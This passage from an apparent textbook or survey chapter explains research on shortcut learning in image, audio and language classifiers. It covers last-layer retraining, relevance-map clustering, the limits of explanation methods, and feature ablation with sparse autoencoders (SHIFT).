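Medical images provide a more realistic test of whether a new final layer removes a shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, had coloured patches stuck to the skin. To balance the groups for retraining and testing, they added patches to some of the malignant images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

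| Group | Standard training | New final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst group rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but that group, malignant lesions without a patch, was the worst only before retraining. Afterwards, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7 per cent. The average accuracy of the two patch-free groups rose only from 79.3 to 81.8 per cent, so for these images retraining the layer mostly replaced missed cancers with false alarms. The original training set had over seven benign images for every malignant one, and balancing the classes would cause this kind of shift with or without patches.

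Le and colleagues themselves point out that no choice of final-layer weights can separate two cues within a single neuron. The new layer gave zero weight to 96 per cent of neurons, including some that responded mainly to patches, but some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when no patch was present and to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from maps of where each neuron is active, and the researchers warn that such maps may be inaccurate and that one dataset may not be typical.

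Judging by the accuracies, patches still seem to matter. Adding a patch to a malignant image made almost no difference to accuracy before retraining (64.4 against 65.0 per cent), but a difference of 13 points afterwards. One possible reason is that added patches look different from real ones, and the new layer learned to treat them as a sign of cancer. In that case, the balanced data introduced a new shortcut.

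### Dividing the error between blocks of layers

Retraining only the final layer tests just one way of dividing the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, generalised the idea by dividing each network into six blocks, from the first layer to the final linear one, and training different blocks on different data. In the "clean" data, a cue such as the background does not predict the label; in the "skewed" data, it nearly always matches the label. They measured all errors on clean test images.

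To build a mixed network, they train two networks in parallel. One learns from clean images. The other copies some of its blocks from the first after every step and trains its remaining blocks on skewed versions of the same images. All blocks therefore adapt to one another throughout training, and the skew is the only difference in what they see. The researchers also build the opposite mixture. Suppose that a cut between early and late blocks gives these results:

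| Early blocks learn from | Late blocks learn from | Test error (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 4% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 20% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | 14% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | 7% |

The skew adds 16 points of error, which Tsoy and Konstantinov split in two ways:

- 16 = (20 − 14) + (14 − 4), or 6 points of *encoding* and 10 of *underuse*. Clean early blocks would save 6 points even with late blocks trained on skewed data, so the skewed early blocks must make the cue easier to exploit. The other 10 points arise because the late blocks neglect core features that clean early blocks supply.
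- 16 = (20 − 7) + (7 − 4), or 13 points of *amplification* and 3 of *forgetting*. Clean training of the late blocks would save 13 points, which measures how much they amplify the cue. The remaining 3 are due to core features that the early blocks no longer supply in usable form.

These are alternative accounts of the same 16 points, so adding a term from one to a term from the other makes no sense.

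The researchers applied the method to four architectures, including one vision transformer, with three cues: backgrounds in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA, and a digit added to the corner of small photographs. No single block accounted for all the added error in any setting. In the transformer trained on the photographs with digits, the six blocks' separate contributions to encoding added up to about 151 per cent of the added error, while their contributions to forgetting added up to about 3 per cent. One skewed block does little harm when the other five can adapt to it, so every block can look harmless when examined individually.

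Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore moved the cut through the network from input to output and recorded how much each block added. They conclude that early layers mostly encode the cue and later ones mostly forget the core features. But where encoding occurred varied, and dataset and architecture together explained over 80 per cent of that variation. In the transformer, the two blocks after the first layer accounted for 80 per cent of the encoding of the corner digit, whereas in CelebA the second-to-last block contributed about 60 per cent of the encoding of gender in every architecture.

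Forgetting was more consistent. In networks that started from ImageNet weights, the final linear layer accounted for 67 to 88 per cent of the forgetting, and the block before it accounted for most of the rest. "Forgetting" is a misleading word for what happens in the final layer, because its input still contains the core features but the layer gives them too little weight.

The Waterbirds results for ResNet-18 connect this to deep feature reweighting. The network's error was 2.1 per cent after clean training and 18.2 per cent after skewed training. The reported shares imply that retraining only the final layer on clean data would reduce the error from 18.2 to about 7.4 per cent. They also imply that training only the final layer on skewed data, with the earlier blocks trained on clean data, would give an error of about 2.2 per cent. The final layer therefore hardly learns the shortcut unless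 the earlier blocks have also trained on skewed data, but retraining it alone would still remove most of the added error.

### Checks that read a single layer

A probe on the last representation of that ResNet-18 could show that information about the bird is largely intact, but it would not measure the 10.8 points of error that a better final layer would remove. A probe on an earlier layer may detect information that later blocks discard. There is also no standard layer at which to look for the cue, because the corner digit and gender were encoded at very different layers.

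Failing to find a core feature in the last representation also does not prove that the network never learned it, because earlier layers may have computed it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted a balanced classifier to features selected from all layers. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.6 per cent, compared with 86.0 for a new final layer alone, so earlier layers held useful information that the last representation lacked or made harder to extract. The gain on a set of skin lesions was similar but within the variation between runs, and accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.8 to 90.9 per cent. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so the last representation is still a reasonable first place to look for a core feature.

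## Finding shortcuts nobody has named

Researchers must already know a cue to probe for it as a shortcut or retrain a network to remove it. Nobody knew about the source tags on the PASCAL VOC horse pictures until researchers examined which pixels a classifier relied on. But examining pictures one by one is slow, and people tend to look at the object and ignore the rest. Methods for finding unknown shortcuts therefore generate explanations for many of a model's answers and identify patterns that recur across the explanations.

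### Clustering relevance maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues call their method Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It works on input-level relevance maps, which divide the credit for an answer among the pixels of the image. The researchers compute the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score for a class and works back through the model to the pixels. At each step, a unit's relevance goes to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

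*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ *R*ⱼ · *z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ,

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer. If a unit with a relevance of 3 received contributions of 4 and 2 from two others, those two get relevances of 2 and 1. The total stays the same throughout, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the class score.

SpRAy has five steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
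2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which makes the comparison faster and more robust.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and cluster the maps according to these links.
4. Use the "eigengap" to judge whether the class has distinct clusters, and how many.
5. Look at the images and maps in each cluster.

The eigengap depends on which maps are linked. Let *W* be a matrix with a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 otherwise, and let *D* be a diagonal matrix containing each map's number of links. The matrix *L* = *D* − *W* has one eigenvalue of zero for every group of maps that has no links to the rest. For example, six maps that form two separate triangles give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding a single link between the triangles changes these to about 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The eigengap is the jump after the second eigenvalue, which still indicates two clusters.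 If clusters overlap heavily, there is no clear jump.

SpRAy grouped the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four clusters. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider. In another, it was on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding, since many of the pictures came from show-jumping events. In the other two, it was on the source tag, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other. SpRAy could separate the tagged pictures without being given the concept of a tag because the relevance was in the same place in many of them. It split this shortcut into two clusters, presumably because the tag's position in the shrunken relevance map depends on the picture's shape.

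A cluster only suggests that a classifier relies on a feature. The edited horse and Ferrari pictures confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag also removed the relevance in that corner of the map and left the rest unchanged. Other maps showed that the same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues think the classifier's design encouraged this. It divides each picture into fixed areas and computes features for each separately, so it can give a heavy weight to whatever usually appears at the bottom edge. PASCAL VOC is also small. The neural network they compared with the classifier was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes zebras and a class of horse, so it already had useful features for the animal itself.

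But the network had its own shortcut, which the researchers had missed when they looked through its maps for all twenty categories. SpRAy showed large eigengaps for aeroplanes, and in one cluster the relevance lay along the edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had made each photograph square by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced strips of plain blue, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers' preprocessing had created this shortcut, so nobody could have found it by inspecting the original photographs.

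### Searching ImageNet

A person can compare the eigenvalues of twenty categories by eye, but ImageNet has a thousand, so Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) ranked its classes automatically in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They clustered each class's relevance maps in several ways and, for each clustering, measured the distance between clusters relative to the spread within them. The average of these measurements is the class's separability score.

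They first tried the separability score on handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, each on data in which a fifth of the examples of one digit had a distinctive colour, and then gave every test image that colour. For five digits, accuracy fell below 30 per cent and the score was high. The score missed the colour shortcut for the digit 8, although the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8. For the digit 1, the score was high, but the colour misled the network comparatively little.

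On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16. They checked by hand the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score strongly indicated that a class contained a likely shortcut. Among the bottom 20 and the random classes, the score did little better than guessing. This is a serious limitation because the random classes could have any score. The score helps people decide where to look first, but a low score doesn't show that a class is free of shortcuts. The researchers also had to decide for themselves what counted as a shortcut.

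Several of the highly separable clusters were suspicious. Pictures of garbage trucks shared a watermark, and pictures of cartons had Chinese characters across the middle and a second watermark in the corner. Many of the stoles (a kind of shawl) were on mannequins, and the relevance was on the mannequins' heads. One cluster of laptops showed the same computer from the same angle, with different patterns on the lid.

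The researchers also clustered relevance at layers inside the network instead of at the pixels. The laptop cluster was easiest to separate at the pixels, but clusters for swimming trunks separated best at the fourth layer. Of the 32 clusters there, the two most separable showed ordinary swimming trunks, and the third showed men's upper bodies. A distinct cluster may therefore reflect a legitimate way of recognising the object, so a person has to judge whether it is a shortcut.

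Cues found this way differ in how much they affect the network. When Anders and colleagues put a jigsaw pattern on every validation image, a comparison network's accuracy collapsed, but the garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect.

Anders and colleagues also tested a method that reads only internal activations. It finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and flags the images that lie furthest from the average along it. Its designers meant it to detect backdoors, which an attacker creates by adding a small mark to training images and changing their labels. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to 10 per cent of all images in a standard dataset and relabelled those images "airplane". The method identified the altered images perfectly. They then put the same patch on a quarter of the real aeroplane images, without changing any labels, and the method did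 barely better than chance.

The relabelled images stand out among the aeroplanes because most of them show something else, such as a cat or a ship. A real aeroplane with a patch would not stand out for that reason. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest a related difficulty, since a feature can affect a network's answers while accounting for little of the variance in its activations.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

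A model can learn a shortcut without class labels. Many image models learn a general-purpose representation from unlabelled pictures or from pictures with captions, and other people then train classifiers on that representation. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in such models. Because there was no class score to explain, they explained why a model represented two images as similar. They multiplied the two representations entry by entry, added up the products, and traced the total back to pairs of patches, one from each image. The resulting map shows parts of the input images, although the similarity it explains is computed from internal representations.

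One of the models was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images and their captions. The researchers trained a classifier on its representation to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections. Overall accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6 per cent. In the smaller and more varied collection it was 75.2 per cent, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40 per cent of negative cases. The similarity maps suggested that this happened because PubMedCLIP represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly on the basis of written annotations on the images.

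The representation may be only part of the problem. Every COVID-19 case came from the smaller collection and most of the negative ones from the larger, so any classifier could improve its accuracy by telling the collections apart. In a more informative experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on several representations of ImageNet pictures to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They then added the logo from the garbage-truck pictures to every truck picture, or kept only the fish pictures that included people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

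| Representation | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo affected only CLIP noticeably, and people in the picture caused the largest losses for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Kauffmann and colleagues trace this to how the models learn. Writing or a face often helps CLIP match a picture with its caption. SimCLR and the similar Barlow Twins compare different crops of one picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both. The fish matters less, so the representation captures it poorly, and every classifier built on that representation has the same problem. The logo's small effect on the network trained with labels agrees with what Anders and colleagues found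 for VGG-16.

In another case, from factory inspection, a simple detector judged whether a product was defective by comparing its picture with pictures of flawless ones. On five kinds of product its F1 score was 0.92, where 1 would mean that it found every defect and raised no false alarms. The maps showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail, the score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

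### Planting a shortcut to test the explanations

Discoveries like these don't show how many shortcuts a method misses. To measure that, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training data. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

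They then verified that the network relied on the cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the answer switched to the class the cue had marked. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution scores each pixel's importance, as relevance maps do, and they tried four gradient-based versions. Training-point ranking orders the training images by their estimated influence on the network's output for a particular test image. Concept activation is used to search inside the network for a concept the user has specified.

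A concept activation vector is the direction *v* given by the weights of a linear probe, which the user trains on some images with a concept and some without. The method that Adebayo and colleagues tested, TCAV, then calculates how fast the score *s* for a class changes as the activations *h* move along that direction:

∇*s*(*h*) · *v*.

The TCAV score is the proportion of the class's images for which this number is positive. In the two-number Waterbirds example, where *s* = *w*₁*b* + *w*₂*g*, the background direction is (0, 1), so the number is *w*₂. It is therefore zero for a network that encodes the background but gives it no weight. However, unbalanced examples can tilt *v* towards the bird direction, as they can with difference-of-means directions, and the number can then be positive even when *w*₂ is zero.

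### What the explanations revealed

Adebayo and colleagues made three main comparisons. First, they compared a method's explanation of a spurious network's answer with an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue, to see whether the method detects a known cue. Second, they compared explanations from spurious and normal networks on images without the cue, to simulate a user who doesn't know about it. If the explanations look alike, the user gets no warning. Third, they examined a normal network's explanations of images containing the cue, to measure false alarms.

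They compared attribution maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1 and random ones close to 0. They regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag with the simplest attribution method, which scores pixels by the gradient alone.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
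|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network's map and the same ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they did nearly as much when the network ignored it. For dogs, the normal network's map was even closer to the ideal map. Guided backpropagation, another of the four methods, was best at highlighting a known tag and also the most prone to false alarms. (Probes for deception in language models raise false alarms too.)

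The last row is harder to interpret. The similarity is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the two networks' maps differed even without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. That is reasonable for someone who has only one network to inspect and can't know what a sound network's map would look like. Two sound networks might also produce different maps, and the comparison doesn't measure by how much.

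Background blur was the hardest cue to detect. Attribution methods did poorly at revealing it on every measure, and TCAV missed it even when the user tested for it. TCAV detected the tag and stripes when the user tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than attribution. But it could not distinguish spurious networks from normal ones when the user tested only ordinary medical concepts.

Training-point ranking did respond to all three cues. When a test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. But the user has to pick such a test image and know what to look for in the results. Because the training images with the cue all come from one class, a user may even take the ranking as a sign that the network has learned the class properly.

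The researchers also asked 200 people to judge whether a network for recognising dog breeds was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew about the possible cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, cue unknown | Normal, cue known | Spurious, cue unknown | Spurious, cue known |
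|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had TCAV and knew about the cues rejected the spurious network. With attribution or TCAV, people who didn't know the cue still rated the spurious network a point lower than the normal one, so the explanations were of some use to them. But their median rating of 3 means they were undecided, and a hospital might well use a network that its reviewers felt unsure about.

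### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain more information than people can extract. They also criticised the similarity scores. Among the artificial attribution maps they made, ideal ones scored 1.000 for detecting a known cue and pure noise scored 0.965.

They replaced the human user with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether a network relies on a cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and its accuracy on the other 60 networks is the explainer divergence score. A score of 50 per cent is equivalent to guessing for any type of explanation, so attribution maps and concepts can be compared directly.

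The images were computer-generated shapes from two datasets, dSprites (2D) and 3dshapes (3D). The cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. Each cell in the table gives the dSprites score first and the 3dshapes score second, in per cent.

| Cue | Attribution | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9 / 100 | 88.7 / 67.5 | 71.5 / 59.5 |
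| Stripe | 83.1 / 99.6 | 88.1 / 86.7 | 70.7 / 72.0 |
| Noise | 71.7 / 98.7 | 79.5 / 70.3 | 74.4 / 56.9 |

All the scores were above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier identified the spurious networks from attribution maps at least 98 per cent of the time, even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to a class that the cue had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that revealed which networks were spurious.

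This doesn't contradict the user study, because the classifier was given explanations from 70 networks that relied on the same cue it had to detect. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have that help. The experiment shows that explanations encode a network's reliance on a cue, but it doesn't provide a way to read that information when nobody has planted the cue and trained a collection of networks on it.

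### Describing the cue in words

A more practical approach is to have other models describe what recurs in the explanations. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this for sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*. They mask parts of a recording in steps of a tenth of a second, observe how the classifier's output changes, and keep the most important tenth of the recording. Six audio-language models describe these fragments, and a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts. They keep a concept if at least three of the six models support it. The method works entirely from the input, whereas others have used an AI agent to label features inside chest X-ray models.

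To test it, the researchers paired five target sounds with others that naturally occur alongside them. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings in which the target sound always came with its companion and another on recordings without the companion. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier trained with the companion did significantly worse when the companion was absent. In the table, recall is the average of this classifier's accuracy on target recordings and its accuracy on other recordings.

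| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Surviving concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3 | 86.8 | laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 89.7 | 76.7 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7 | 57.9 | speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 88.9 | 71.3 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79.1 | 79.7 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

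The classifiers learned four shortcuts. The method described three of them correctly but described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". A person could still identify the wind by listening to the recordings. One of the six audio-language models did name it, but the others' outputs didn't support this. The bird classifier may also have relied on the wind less than its recall suggests. Even the classifier trained without wind did 8.3 points better on the windy recordings, so these were probably easier to begin with.

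Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that no companion sound appeared among the concepts for a classifier that hadn't learned to use it. But an auditor who didn't know what to expect would have to investigate "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", which appeared alongside "applause" for the applause classifier trained without laughter. The "explosion" was misidentified applause, and the beep was probably music that the masking had cut short. Crowd noise was present in most of the recordings, so the classifier may have been using it.

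### Comparing where networks look

Words help little when people cannot perceive the cue. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally cannot do by looking. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) addresses such cases with a method called OSCAR. It compares the network under test with two others: a reference network trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and a network trained to predict sex.

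OSCAR makes an attribution map for each test image, divides it into regions and ranks the regions by importance. The median ranks over all the images form a profile of where a network finds its evidence. The question is whether the tested network's profile resembles the sex predictor's by more than the reference network would explain. Let *r*(TS) be the correlation between the profiles of the tested network and the sex predictor, and let *r*(TR) and *r*(SR) be their correlations with the reference. The partial correlation is

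(*r*(TS) − *r*(TR) *r*(SR)) / √((1 − *r*(TR)²)(1 − *r*(SR)²)).

Suppose *r*(TR) and *r*(SR) are both 0.5. If *r*(TS) is 0.25, the partial correlation is zero, because the reference accounts for all of the resemblance. If *r*(TS) is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.73. This adjustment also partly protects against the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, since a region that receives attribution in every network will also receive it in the reference.

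Achara and colleagues tested the method on hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In the training sets for faces and X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 images were exceptions to the link between the label and the person's sex. The partial correlations for ResNet-50 were about 0.96 for faces and 0.90 for X-rays, and a three-dimensional version of the network reached 0.89 on brain scans. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces.

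They also trained linear probes to predict sex from each network's last representation before the output. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.982 for the most biased face network and 0.972 for the balanced one. For chest X-rays, the scores were 0.924 and 0.909. The balanced networks had much better worst-group accuracy and a much lower partial correlation, but they encoded sex almost as clearly as the biased ones, so a probe alone would hardly have distinguished them.

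Because OSCAR reduces the whole dataset to one profile, it can miss a cue that appears in different places in different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, calculate the correlation separately for each image and map how much each region contributes to it. They make a second map of the evidence that the tested network shares with the reference, and cluster the images using both maps. In tests on five datasets, including Waterbirds, chest X-rays and skin lesions, they found that a single dataset can contain several recurring patterns. Some clusters had much higher error rates than others, so an auditor can start with the images the network is most likely to get wrong.

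A region can stand out on these maps because the tested network and the sex predictor both rank it lower than expected from the reference. A region's contribution is the product of two numbers, one for each network. Each number measures how much higher or lower the network ranks the region than expected. If both numbers are −1.5, the contribution is +2.25, the same as if both were +1.5.

Both methods also require a label for the attribute that might be behind the shortcut, such as sex or type of background. They can show where a network finds evidence of that attribute, even evidence no person can see, but somebody has to suspect the attribute first. Finding the tags on the horse pictures this way would have required labeling which pictures had a tag.

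## Correcting a shortcut through the representation

If a network uses the same regions of a scan as a model that predicts sex, it may be relying on sex, but this overlap doesn't prove it. The strongest evidence of reliance comes from changing only the network's internal representation of the concept. This evidence depends on how well the experimenter isolates the concept, because switching off a feature that mixes gender with profession can change the network's answers through either one.

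The same change can also correct the network. This is most useful when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in training, because retraining the final layer depends mainly on examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

### Switching off gender in a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built such a case from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

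After ordinary training, the classifier named the right profession for 61.9 per cent of the test set. Its answers matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, 87.4 per cent of the time. These two figures reveal how it did on each kind of biography. Let *p* be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and *q* its accuracy on the other two groups. Then

(*p* + *q*) / 2 = 61.9 and (*p* + 100 − *q*) / 2 = 87.4,

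which gives *p* = 99.3 and *q* = 24.5. The classifier was almost always right when gender pointed to the right profession, and wrong three times out of four when it didn't.

To correct it, the researchers used a method they call SHIFT:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to rewrite the language model's activations, at many points in the model, as combinations of features.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's error on the training set would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with the largest effects.
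3. Have a person judge which of these features are irrelevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same unbalanced data with those features still off.

The second step involves far too many features to switch off one at a time, so the researchers estimated each feature's effect from gradients. If a feature has activation *a* and the error *m* changes at a rate d*m*/d*a*, setting the feature to zero changes the error by roughly −*a* · d*m*/d*a*. For an activation of 3 and a rate of −0.2, the error would rise by 0.6, so the feature helps the classifier. Because the rate can change as the activation falls from *a* to zero, they measured it at ten points along the way.

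This step cannot separate gender from profession, since both are equally helpful on the training set, so a person has to judge the features. For each of the 67 features they had kept, the researchers looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. Without using any more labelled examples, they judged 55 of the features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women in women's biographies.

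The table gives accuracy on the test set in per cent. A classifier that ignored gender would match it half the time.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features off, chosen by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
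| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The second row is direct evidence that the classifier relied on the 55 features. Its weights and the biographies were unchanged, but its answers largely stopped following gender once those features were turned off. With retraining, it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

The autoencoders were essential to the method. The researchers also tried it on individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Crowdworkers rated the interpretability of the most influential features at 81.5 out of 100 and that of the most influential neurons at 36.0. Even when the researchers used the balanced set's labels to choose which neurons to switch off, the worst-group accuracy was only 41.5 per cent.

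Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for removing unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. Their experiment is a weak test of that claim, because they had chosen gender as the shortcut and judged the features themselves. Someone who didn't know what to look for might have kept some of the 55 features. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and nobody can inspect a shortcut in that remainder.

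### How far the result depends on the dictionary

Other researchers have since repeated the biographies experiment with different autoencoders and models. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) adapted the autoencoders to the subject by training them further on 8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text similar to five biographies. Switching off features in these autoencoders gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.5 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for the general autoencoders. Retraining the classifier reduced the advantage to half a percentage point.

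Some of this gain may come from how Muhamed and colleagues chose the features. They used the balanced set's labels instead of human judgement, and tried switching off between 1 and 200 features. But their figures for the general autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained by choosing features by hand, so the two rows may not be comparable.

SHIFT can only switch off features that the dictionary contains. In their other, more informative experiment, they cut the general dictionary to an eighth of its size, so it probably lacked many relevant features. Worst-group accuracy was 48.6 per cent, and retraining raised it only to 57.1.

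In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the test to two larger language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on profession, then worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. The last row is a simpler baseline, a linear probe that uses only a few autoencoder features.

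| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| Sparse probe | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |

In the larger models, switching off features was not enough by itself. Gender accuracy in Gemma-2-2B fell from 79.5 to 51.6 per cent, so the classifier had nearly stopped following gender, but it still got more than a quarter of the professions wrong. Retraining it on the unbalanced data raised profession accuracy to 94.2 per cent. The representation must therefore still have contained information about profession, which the old weights used poorly because they were learned while gender was available. The sparse probe did almost as well as the retrained classifier on both Gemma models, which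 weakens the case for the more elaborate method on this dataset.

Yin and colleagues also found a faster way to choose candidate features. They fit a linear regression that predicts the label from the features at a single layer, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. On Gemma-2-2B this took 47 seconds, compared with 371 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting features, and the accuracies were similar or slightly better. The regression finds features that correlate with the label, whether or not the classifier uses them, so the only evidence that the classifier relies on them comes from switching them off afterwards.

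Removing the person from the procedure has worked much less well. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT for Bias in Bios and a collection of Amazon reviews. It trains a probe to predict the misleading signal, such as gender, and switches off the features that contribute most to that probe. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

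(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before).

On this scale, Marks and colleagues' hand-picked features would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) ran the automated version on Pythia-70M with 20 features switched off. Its best score was 0.066 for professors and nurses, and between 0.013 and 0.045 for three other pairs of professions.

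The two procedures differ in several ways, so human judgement may explain only part of the gap. Marks and colleagues switched off 55 features throughout the model, while Gadgil and colleagues switched off 20 at one layer. A comparison by Gadgil and colleagues suggests that the number matters. When they pooled eight autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points, the score for professors and nurses fell to 0.021. They suggest that the pool contained more than 20 similar gender features, so some remained active. A small effect from switching features off is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores a concept, because the classifier may still use the concept through other features.

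Random starting points also raise a more basic question, which is whether a feature belongs to the network or only to one autoencoder's description of it. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer of an image network and paired each feature in one with the feature in another that pointed in the most similar direction. Li then switched off each member of a pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. If *d* is the change caused by the first feature and *d*′ the change caused by its partner, the pair passes when

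|*d*′ − *d*|² / |*d*|² ≤ 0.25,

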